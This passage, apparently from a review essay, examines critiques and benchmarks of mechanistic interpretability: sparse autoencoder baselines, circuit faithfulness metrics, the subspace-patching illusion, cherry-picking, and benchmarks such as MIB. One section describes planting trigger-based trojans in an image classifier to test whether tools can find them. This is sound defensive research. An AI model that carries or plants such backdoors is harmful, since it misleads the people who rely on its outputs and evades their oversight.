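- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and may move only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
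- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature are random and never change.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tests whether changing features can change one fact without changing others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

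No single baseline produced all three matches. The detailed results for one type of autoencoder are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

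The frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and restricted autoencoders 30 times on each measure. The trained version was significantly better in 21 comparisons for probing with one feature and in 20 for editing, even though each comparison used only three training runs. It was better at reconstruction in all 30.

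The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still turn a direction a long way towards a true feature. Suppose **r** is a direction's random starting point and **f** is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction 0.8**r** + 0.6**f** satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within the limit of any given feature, but this does not rule out such partial alignment. However, when they tightened the limit to 0.95, under which the similarity in the example could reach only 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which is evidence in their favour.

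The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that and the frozen decoder 0.05, so editing does distinguish learned directions from random ones at this layer. At a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which shows only that none of them could edit the facts.

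The probing result is a stronger criticism of the metric. The autoencoder had 73,728 features, and the test uses whichever one best separates examples of a concept from the rest. With so many features, some will do this by chance. Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to testing many hypotheses in high-dimensional data, and cite a 2009 brain-imaging study by Craig Bennett and colleagues that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

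Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of features and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the TopK type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

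These autoencoders missed features that existed, even though the conditions were set up to suit them. The artificial features pointed in random directions and occurred independently, so the percentages may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders themselves.

### What counts as removing a component

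Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling, or ablating, everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour survives. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that the resulting score was highly sensitive to choices that look like technical details. Researchers can replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. They can disable whole components or only particular connections between them, at every word or only at some.

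GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle of milk with "Mary". If a researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, those averages still carry the information that the text contains two names and a gift, so the circuit only has to determine which name to choose. If the researcher uses zeros, the circuit may also have to determine what kind of sentence it is. In a hypothetical case, the full model might score "Mary" 3 points above "John", while the circuit scores it 2.7 points above with averages and 1.2 with zeros. The same circuit's faithfulness would then be 90% with averages and 40% with zeros.

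Miller and colleagues concluded that a circuit's score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. XAI researchers face the same choice when they use integrated gradients, which compare an image with a baseline meant to represent the absence of its features. The baseline could be a black image or a blurred copy, and the two can give different maps.

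This problem is in the metric, and reporting which ablation was used solves much of it. A circuit that scores well under one ablation does reproduce the behaviour under that ablation. Joshi and colleagues say that such a test supports a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation on the prompts tested, but does not show that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit. The invented circuit's score of 40% would be a reason to describe it more narrowly, as the part that chooses between two names.

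### The subspace-patching illusion

Causal tests are the usual defence against the charge that mechanistic interpretability repeats the saliency-map mistake, but they can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed this in 2023 for experiments that patch only one direction within an activation.

A tiny network is enough to show their point. It takes a number *x*, stores it in three hidden neurons as (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output always equals *x*. The first neuron equals *x* but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

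A researcher who does not know this decides to test the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons:

1. With *x* = 1 the hidden neurons are (1, 0, 1), and with *x* = 5 they are (5, 0, 5).
2. The activation's component along the test direction is 0.71 in one case and 3.54 in the other, a difference of 2.83.
3. Patching adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the first activation, which gives (3, 2, 1).
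4. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network never uses either of the neurons involved. The direction still appears to be where it stores *x*, because the patch makes the network behave exactly as if *x* had changed from 1 to 5. The first neuron supplied the information about *x*, and the patch carried it into the second, which is always inactive in normal operation. Patching either neuron alone would have left the output at 1.

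Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in a real model, on the Mary-and-John task and in recall of facts. They argued that it helps explain why ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a model, can succeed at layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. They did not reject subspace patching, but recommended looking for additional evidence, as in their Mary-and-John example where earlier circuit analysis supported the direction they patched.

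Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Geiger had helped develop the methods under criticism, including the 2023 search for directions that match the variables of an algorithm. Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues defined an illusion so broadly that intuitive and desirable explanations could count as one. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

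A second invented network illustrates the argument about the definition. It stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, in two neurons as (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), and outputs the second neuron. Changing *a* moves both neurons equally, so *a* lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Suppose a researcher starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives (1, 1), and patches that direction from a run with *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, which gives (9, 1). The result is (5, 5) and the output is 5, which is correct for *a* = 5 and *b* = 0. But half the direction lies on the first neuron, which does not affect the output. If the researcher removes that half and patches only the second neuron, the effect disappears, because that neuron's value is 1 in both runs. A test that rejects a direction when this happens would reject this one, although it represents *a* perfectly.

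The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. In Wu and Geiger's tradition, a direction represents *a* if swapping it always has the effect that changing *a* should have. Makelov and colleagues also require the swap to act through a route that the network normally uses. This requirement matters for safety, because explaining how a model decides to deceive means finding the route it actually takes. For steering a model's behaviour, a dormant route may work just as well.

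The reply does not change the arithmetic of the three-neuron example, in which a successful patch points to the wrong neurons. It is much less certain how often this happens in large models. Researchers can check for it by testing whether the patched activation resembles any that the model produces on its own. In the example it does not, because the second neuron is always zero when the model runs unpatched.

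### Tests from inside the field

People who work on these methods ran all five sets of tests on autoencoders, circuits and subspace patching. Nanda co-wrote the paper on subspace patching, and Chughtai co-wrote the one on circuit scores and was a lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Korznikov and Galichin had proposed their own type of sparse autoencoder the year before, and Huang and colleagues later proposed a fix that raised the survival of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Joshi and colleagues also say that the interpretability community found many of these problems itself.

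The commenter also complained that the community took a long time to notice the failure of autoencoder features. XAI researchers were no faster. Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation nearly four years after its publication, while Heap and colleagues published their test in January 2025, fifteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The complaint is fairer if it means that researchers had not read earlier XAI work, because anyone evaluating autoencoders could have borrowed the idea of a randomised model, which had been available since 2018. Korznikov and colleagues used the same logic, under a title that closely echoes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but did not cite that paper.

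## Does the field rest on hand-picked examples and easy tasks?

Tests on autoencoders and circuits can show whether a particular explanation holds up, but not how often a method produces good explanations, because that also depends on which neurons, circuits and tasks the researchers chose to examine. Räuker, Ho and colleagues raised this problem in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of over 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, applied the criticism to mechanistic interpretability in a series of forum posts in 2023.

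Casper complained that researchers build their arguments around selected examples and examine many candidates without correcting for how many they examined. He said they do not explain why they chose their tasks, and that they choose tasks a person could program by hand. He also called the research valuable and said his own thinking was based on it.

### Selected images and neurons

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, which suggests what the neuron detects. Olah and colleagues popularised the method in a 2017 article whose cover images are easy to describe. Casper compared those images with random visualisations of a deep layer of another image classifier, Inception-v4. He found the random ones much less clear and said that, in his experience with the method, they were typical.

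The comparison is informal, since Casper judged the images by eye and looked at one layer of a different network. He also admitted to putting the most favorable examples in the first figures of his own papers, and accepted that such examples help readers. But he objected to papers whose argument consists of one such example after another.

The 2017 article by Olah and colleagues interprets one neuron as responding to cats, foxes and car bonnets, and checks this against the photographs that most excited the neuron. Casper thought the bonnets looked more like pool tables. He called the interpretation a great hypothesis but doubted that the evidence gave a complete account, since a neuron's top examples can mislead, as they had in BERT. He also asked why synthetic images were needed if photographs were used to check the interpretation. In a 2020 experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, people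 predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images.

A commenter replied that the 2017 article had already explained what synthetic images add. If every photograph that activates a neuron shows a dog on grass, for instance, the neuron may be responding to the dog or to the grass, and a synthetic image can show which. Casper accepted this as a reason to use both kinds of image but still thought that testing the method on a task would have made a stronger case.

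Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They argue that it makes methods look better than they are and favours methods that can explain only simple things. For example, a method that ties features to combinations of neurons covers every feature that belongs to a single neuron, and many others. Comparing it with a single-neuron method only on single-neuron features would hide that advantage.

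Their evidence that hand-picking examples is pervasive is weaker. They cite a dozen works in which a method performed well on only a fraction of examples. This shows that hand-picked examples can mislead, but not how many authors hand-pick them. Casper tried to avoid cherry-picking papers to criticize by taking every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. He found four and thought that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. But none of the four studied circuits, so the sample is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

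The habit also predates the term "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and reported ones that tracked quotation marks or brackets.

### Searching through many candidates

Casper criticized *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on circuits, on statistical grounds. A large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and Olah and colleagues presented a few without correcting for how many they could have examined. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant neurons at a 5% significance threshold, about 500 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.0005% for each neuron.

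*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error in a language model. Its authors ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Without a correction, some correlations passed the 5% significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The authors expected a correction to remove these results.

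Olah and colleagues did not calculate such probabilities, so they had no threshold to adjust. The nearest equivalent would have been to report how many groups of neurons they examined before choosing the ones they showed. Selection also does less harm when researchers then test their choice with new evidence, as the curve-detector team did. Casper himself said the team's work left little room for doubt.

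### The choice of tasks

Casper listed curve detection, induction heads, indirect objects and modular addition as tasks that researchers had studied in detail. He said that researchers had not explained in their papers why they chose these tasks, none of which seemed especially relevant to safety. He suggested that some results might therefore be "effectively p-hacked", meaning that researchers had tried various options until one worked, but he gave no evidence that any team had done this.

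Suppose a team tries twenty behaviours, finds a clear circuit for one and publishes it. The circuit may be correct, but publishing only the success makes the method look more reliable than it is. Anyone who expects similar success with the next behaviour will probably be disappointed.

Casper's most concrete example concerns the indirect-object study by Wang and colleagues, who explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Casper applied their three steps to a different story, in which Alice tells Bob about Charlie's birthday and says that Charlie would like some roller skates. Bob then gives a pair to someone, and the model has to name that person.

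| Step | Mary and John | Charlie's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Find the names | Mary, John, John | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie, Bob |
| Remove any name that occurs more than once | John | Bob and Charlie |
| Predict the remaining name | Mary | Alice |
| Correct answer | Mary | Charlie |

Casper reported that GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Charlie". The three steps therefore cannot be the model's whole method for identifying indirect objects.

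This shows that the task's name covers more kinds of sentence than Wang and colleagues explained, but it does not refute their account of the sentences they studied, in which one of two names is repeated. Casper also checked only the model's answer, not its internal workings. The heads from the published circuit might still be active on the sentence about Charlie, with some other part of the model overriding them.

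Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another safety researcher, pointed out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the indirect-object analysis explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it considers those two names. The analysis also covers only one small model predicting one word.

### Tasks that a person could program

Casper argued that easy tasks give researchers an unrealistic advantage. An induction head can be described as a two-state machine that either finds an earlier match and returns the next word or continues the search. A person who could write that program can easily guess that a network has learned it. But engineers use neural networks for problems they cannot program by hand, and Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have complicated causes too.

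Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, fits this argument less well. A person would program it by adding the numbers and taking the remainder. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer had instead learned to represent the numbers as angles and to combine them with trigonometric identities such as:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The task was easy, but the mechanism was not an obvious guess.

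Casper's point about scale is harder to answer. Räuker and colleagues observed in 2022 that many successes in circuit analysis involved toy models and intensive work by human experts. Casper noted that the main induction-head study examined the heads directly in small models but relied mostly on correlations and analogy in large ones. The study described some of its interventional evidence as weak.

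Casper concluded that mechanistic researchers in AI safety should focus on automating the search for hypotheses. One commenter thought this standard was slightly too strict, and suggested it would be enough for human labour to grow far more slowly than the size of the network.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Casper said that the field needs both basic science and engineering. He complained that basic understanding received the "lion's share" of the effort.

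### Working circuits in random networks

Another of Casper's objections applies even when a circuit performs its task well. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and Kembhavi left an image classifier's weights at their random values and used an algorithm that learned only which connections to keep. The algorithm scored every connection, ran the network with the highest-scoring ones, and adjusted the scores to reduce errors. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, it found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

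Shen, Yao and colleagues did something similar for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They reused one random layer several times, keeping a different set of connections each time. With an embedding layer from a trained model, the resulting network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one test and 92% of a larger one's on another.

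The original random networks could not perform these tasks, so the search for a good subnetwork was a form of training. The resulting "circuit" did not explain anything the full network had been doing. Casper warned that researchers could make the same mistake when searching for circuits in a trained model. They might find a subnetwork that performs the task in isolation, although the full model performs it differently. He wondered whether this could have happened in the indirect-object study.

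The risk depends on how much freedom the search has. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, far fewer than the number of ways to choose among the tens of millions of connections in a Wide ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues chose heads for their measured effects inside the full model, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues selected connections to make a subnetwork perform well. Automated methods that choose individual connections have more freedom, so they need stricter checks.

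Removing a circuit gives better evidence of whether the full model uses it than running the circuit alone, because removing an unused circuit should do little harm. But the test can miss a real mechanism if another part of the model compensates for the loss.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal statistics to these questions. They tested two synthetic circuits, which other researchers had built into transformers by hand, and four circuits discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits were the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit, which predicts, for example, that a war beginning in 1973 ended in a later year, and a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation.

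They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of all inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to it. They applied the Bonferroni correction here because they tested many connections.

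| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the discovered circuits that passed any test came from toy models. This supports Casper's suspicion that success on toy models is weak evidence of success on larger ones, although four circuits are a small sample.

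A circuit can also fail the equivalence test because of small differences, since the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every input would fail. Passing the equivalence and independence tests can be misleading too, because a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

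They also compared the discovered circuits with random ones and concluded that they were "far from being random subnetworks". The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random subnetworks that kept 90% of the model's connections. But this does not fully answer Casper, because nobody had selected those random subnetworks for good performance, and Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetworks would beat random ones too.

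The removal test is more relevant. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model, which suggests that the models use these circuits. But Shi and colleagues warned against relying on this test alone, because in two cases removing the circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

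The circuits also contained unnecessary parts. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a circuit search finds an equally convincing circuit there, the search is too flexible. The paper describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of what it recommends. It also cites exhaustive searches of toy models, which found many incompatible explanations even for random networks.

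### How much of a component an explanation covers

A researcher can avoid choosing favourable prompts by testing an explanation on ordinary text. Ryan Greenblatt and other safety researchers discussed how to do this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from 2023. They considered replacing an attention head with a short program that does only what the explanation says. The researcher then measures how much of the head's contribution the program restores, compared with replacing the head's output by its average:

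share recovered = (loss with average − loss with program) / (loss with average − loss of full model)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. If the loss were 3.20 with the original head, 3.30 with the head ablated and 3.28 with the program in its place, the program would recover 0.02 of the 0.10 difference, or 20%. One participant guessed that a strict induction program would recover 10–20% for an induction head, and another thought this agreed with causal-scrubbing results. A head can therefore clearly perform induction on repeated random words and still do mostly other things on ordinary text.

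The best case mentioned in the dialogue was a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression, lowering the probability of a word that the model would otherwise wrongly repeat from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to that behaviour preserved 77% of its contribution, while restricting it to a more specific account of what determines which words it suppresses preserved 30–40%. One participant recalled that the researchers had also sampled cases in which the head helped most, and mostly found variants of copy suppression. This is close to the test on randomly selected cases that Räuker and colleagues had urged.

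Segerie gives a similar example from a causal-scrubbing study of induction in a two-layer model. The researchers refined their hypothesis four times and restored 86% of the loss, but did not expect to reach hypotheses that were both fully specific and fully understandable. In both examples, making an explanation more complete made it less informative.

The participants disagreed about how high an explanation needs to score. One pointed out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score highly while omitting everything that distinguishes it from a much weaker model, including any dangerous abilities. By this participant's rough calculation, explanations might need to score about 99%. Another replied that the important differences probably lie in a few places where the larger model gets something right, so an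 explanation of those could be useful without covering the rest.

### Do recent papers report their failures?

Räuker and colleagues asked researchers to state when a method works only in limited cases, and at least one leading paper has since done so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how learned features influence one another as the model answers a particular prompt. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in the paper were successes.

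That disclosure should change how readers understand the case studies, because about one attempt in four gave a satisfying result. The figure is rough, since the researchers decided for themselves what counted as satisfying and did not draw their prompts at random from the model's ordinary use. A team using the method on an unfamiliar behaviour could do better or worse.

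## Does the field lack benchmarks, and what have the existing ones shown?

Lindsey and colleagues had to judge for themselves how often their method succeeded. A benchmark replaces such judgements with fixed tasks and a score that anyone can compute. Casper wrote in 2023 that meaningful benchmarks for interpretability hardly existed. Researchers in both communities have since built several, and some popular tools, especially sparse autoencoders, have scored poorly on them. Some of the scores have also proved unreliable.

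### What the critics asked for

Calls to evaluate explanations predate the term "mechanistic interpretability". In 2017 the explainable-AI researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three ways to do it. Experts can use the explanation in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. Ordinary people can use it in a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. Researchers can also measure a proxy for quality without involving people, such as the explanation's length. Evaluations that take less effort show less about whether the explanation is useful.

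Casper thought a good interpretability tool should help a person or an automated system do at least one of three things: predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by changing its parameters, or replace it with a simpler program derived from its internals. His main reason was that researchers have no known correct explanation of a neural network to check their own against, so they fall back on intuition. In his example, a neuron's visualisation looks like dogs. Calling it a dog neuron is a guess, and showing that it responds to photographs of dogs is only weak support. He also wanted the researcher to remove the neuron and test what happened.

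Casper also criticized papers that do report numbers. If every team invents its own test, each can choose the measure that makes its method look good. He admitted that one of his own earlier papers had a version of this problem, because it judged ways of grouping neurons only by proxy measures.

### Finding planted trojans

Casper's own benchmark plants faults in a network so that the right answers are known. These faults, called trojans, make the network give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by training it further on data that included a small share of mislabelled images with triggers. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

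| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the four trojans worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

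The researchers then tested tools that generate images meant to make the network produce a particular output. These tools need no examples of the trigger, which matters because a user who had such examples could find the fault by looking at the network's mistakes. For each trojan, people saw generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. A thousand people took part, 100 for each of nine tools and 100 who saw images from all nine together.

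Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked on the style trojans. People did best when shown the images from all nine tools together, but the margin was not statistically significant. The best of the seven existing tools was one that Casper, one of the benchmark's designers, had helped develop in 2021. The other two tools were new variants of it.

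Casper and colleagues found the ten internal neurons that did most to raise the score of the trojan's target class, and used feature visualisation to show what activated them. This helped people less than visualising the output neuron directly. They suggested that several neurons usually recognise a trigger together, and that many of the neurons that raise the target class's score have little to do with the trojan. They also tested 16 saliency methods on an image that contained the trigger. Most did not reliably mark the trigger better than an edge detector did, which fits the findings of Adebayo and colleagues.

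The benchmark has limits, and Casper and colleagues name most of them. The test is narrow, with only twelve trojans and a multiple-choice survey. Networks learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so real faults are probably harder to find. The benchmark fits Casper's idea of a useful task better than any later benchmark, but it included no method for tracing circuits, so it gives only indirect evidence about the research he was criticising.

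### Known circuits and linguistic tests

Circuit research faces the same difficulty, since nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and fellow safety researchers built InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose circuits are known. Other researchers had already written a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network does what the program specifies, but its weights look nothing like those that training produces. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers to have the same causal structure as the program, extending the 2021 NLP method that had turned interchange interventions into a training objective. InterpBench is limited because hand-written circuits only perform simple tasks.

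NLP researchers took their test cases from language instead. In *CausalGym* (2024), Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts compared how well different methods find the parts of a model that control its grammar. One case study concerns words such as "ever", which English allows in "no one has ever left" but not in "someone has ever left". Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from Geiger's 2023 work on alignments, performed impressively. It uses labelled examples to learn a direction in the activations that behaves like a chosen variable. To make the comparison fairer, Arora and colleagues also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a safeguard from probing, to interventions.

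Jing Huang and colleagues, including Geiger and Potts, published RAVEL the same year. It tests whether a method can change one fact in a model's activations without disturbing others, the kind of causal editing on which Korznikov and colleagues later compared autoencoders. Given the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", the researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly stores the continent with the corresponding part from a prompt about a city in Asia. The model should then answer "Asia". A method that replaces the entire activation fails because it also changes the other facts about the city.

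### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a common standard for all such methods. Belinkov, who had complained in 2023 that others ignored the NLP literature, conceived the project. Wiegreffe, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, was one of its three leaders, and two of its other authors had worked on InterpBench.

MIB addresses several of Casper's complaints. It standardizes the tasks, the models and the alternative inputs used for patching, and it keeps a test set private. Researchers submit their circuits to a public leaderboard for scoring. Mueller and colleagues say they chose two of the four tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and arithmetic, because others had studied them heavily, and added two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had studied those. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million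 parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

One part of MIB scores methods that find circuits. The basic measure is faithfulness:

f = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

The score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. Suppose the full model scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores −1. A circuit that scores 5 then has a faithfulness of 6/4, or 1.5. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the score.

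Whether a faithfulness score of 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims, so they defined a measure for each, averaged over circuits containing from 0.1% to all of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A method whose circuits always scored 1.5 would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while one whose circuits always scored 1 would have a CPR of 1 and a perfect CMD of 0.

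The table gives the CMD on two tasks. The last column is for a transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, following the approach of InterpBench. The score in that column is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it.

| Method | CMD, Mary and John, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | CMD, hard science questions, Llama 3.1 (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
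|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | Too slow to run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, other prompt's activations | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

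Attribution patching uses gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each connection. Mueller and colleagues judged the version with integrated gradients on the inputs the best overall. It came close to reproducing the model on the well-studied Mary-and-John task, but its error was several times larger on the science questions. This supports the suspicion that results on well-studied tasks make the methods look better than they are.

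The last column is more troubling because the methods rank differently on the only test that checks circuits against a known answer. Information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions, did worse than random on the science questions but recovered the known circuit as well as the overall winner did. Using average activations made attribution patching much worse on the Mary-and-John sentences but better at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues explain part of the pattern by noting that their evaluation ablates components by inserting activations from another prompt, which suits methods that find circuits the same way. They attribute the poor result for exact patching partly to having run it on fewer examples, since it is so slow. The known-circuit test uses a single small network, so it can't settle which methods are best.

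The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a one. If a researcher replaces that "carry" value with the one from 30 plus 47, which is zero, the carrying algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. The method proposes where the model stores the value, and scores a point each time an interchange intervention at that location makes the model's answer match the algorithm's. The table shows the percentage of matches for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers.

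| Method | Position of the right choice (simple questions) | Position of the right choice (easy science questions) | A city's continent | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse in these tests than the plain neurons they are supposed to improve on. The researchers used labelled examples to choose both the neurons and the features, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, the tests covered variables that researchers had already thought of, and the usual argument for autoencoders is that they may find features nobody thought to look for.

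DAS has an advantage on MIB because it learns its directions by maximising the same measure that MIB reports, though on separate training data. Casper had warned against judging a tool by the quantity it was trained on. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that DAS's success is unsurprising and treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn without labels. DAS also does well on CausalGym and RAVEL, and it shares an author with all three benchmarks. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but a test from outside the group would be stronger evidence.

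No method found good evidence that the models carry a one when adding, and results on Google's Gemma 2 were at chance. Because the researchers had guessed the algorithm, it is unclear from the scores whether the methods missed the carried one or the models add numbers some other way.

### A shared task at BlackboxNLP

NLP researchers often make progress through shared tasks, in which several teams compete on the same data. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on one built around MIB. Only three teams entered methods for finding circuits, eight in all, and one team entered two for finding variables.

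Combining several existing methods gave the best CPR. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the combination scored 2.43, against 1.85 for the earlier overall winner. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of examples to the next. Its method got some of the best CMD scores, where lower is better, but did much worse on some tasks. On simple multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, it scored 0.45, while the best existing method scored 0.09. A method that traces whole paths through the network matched the best on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. Without the fixed set of models, a reader might have seen only the GPT-2 result.

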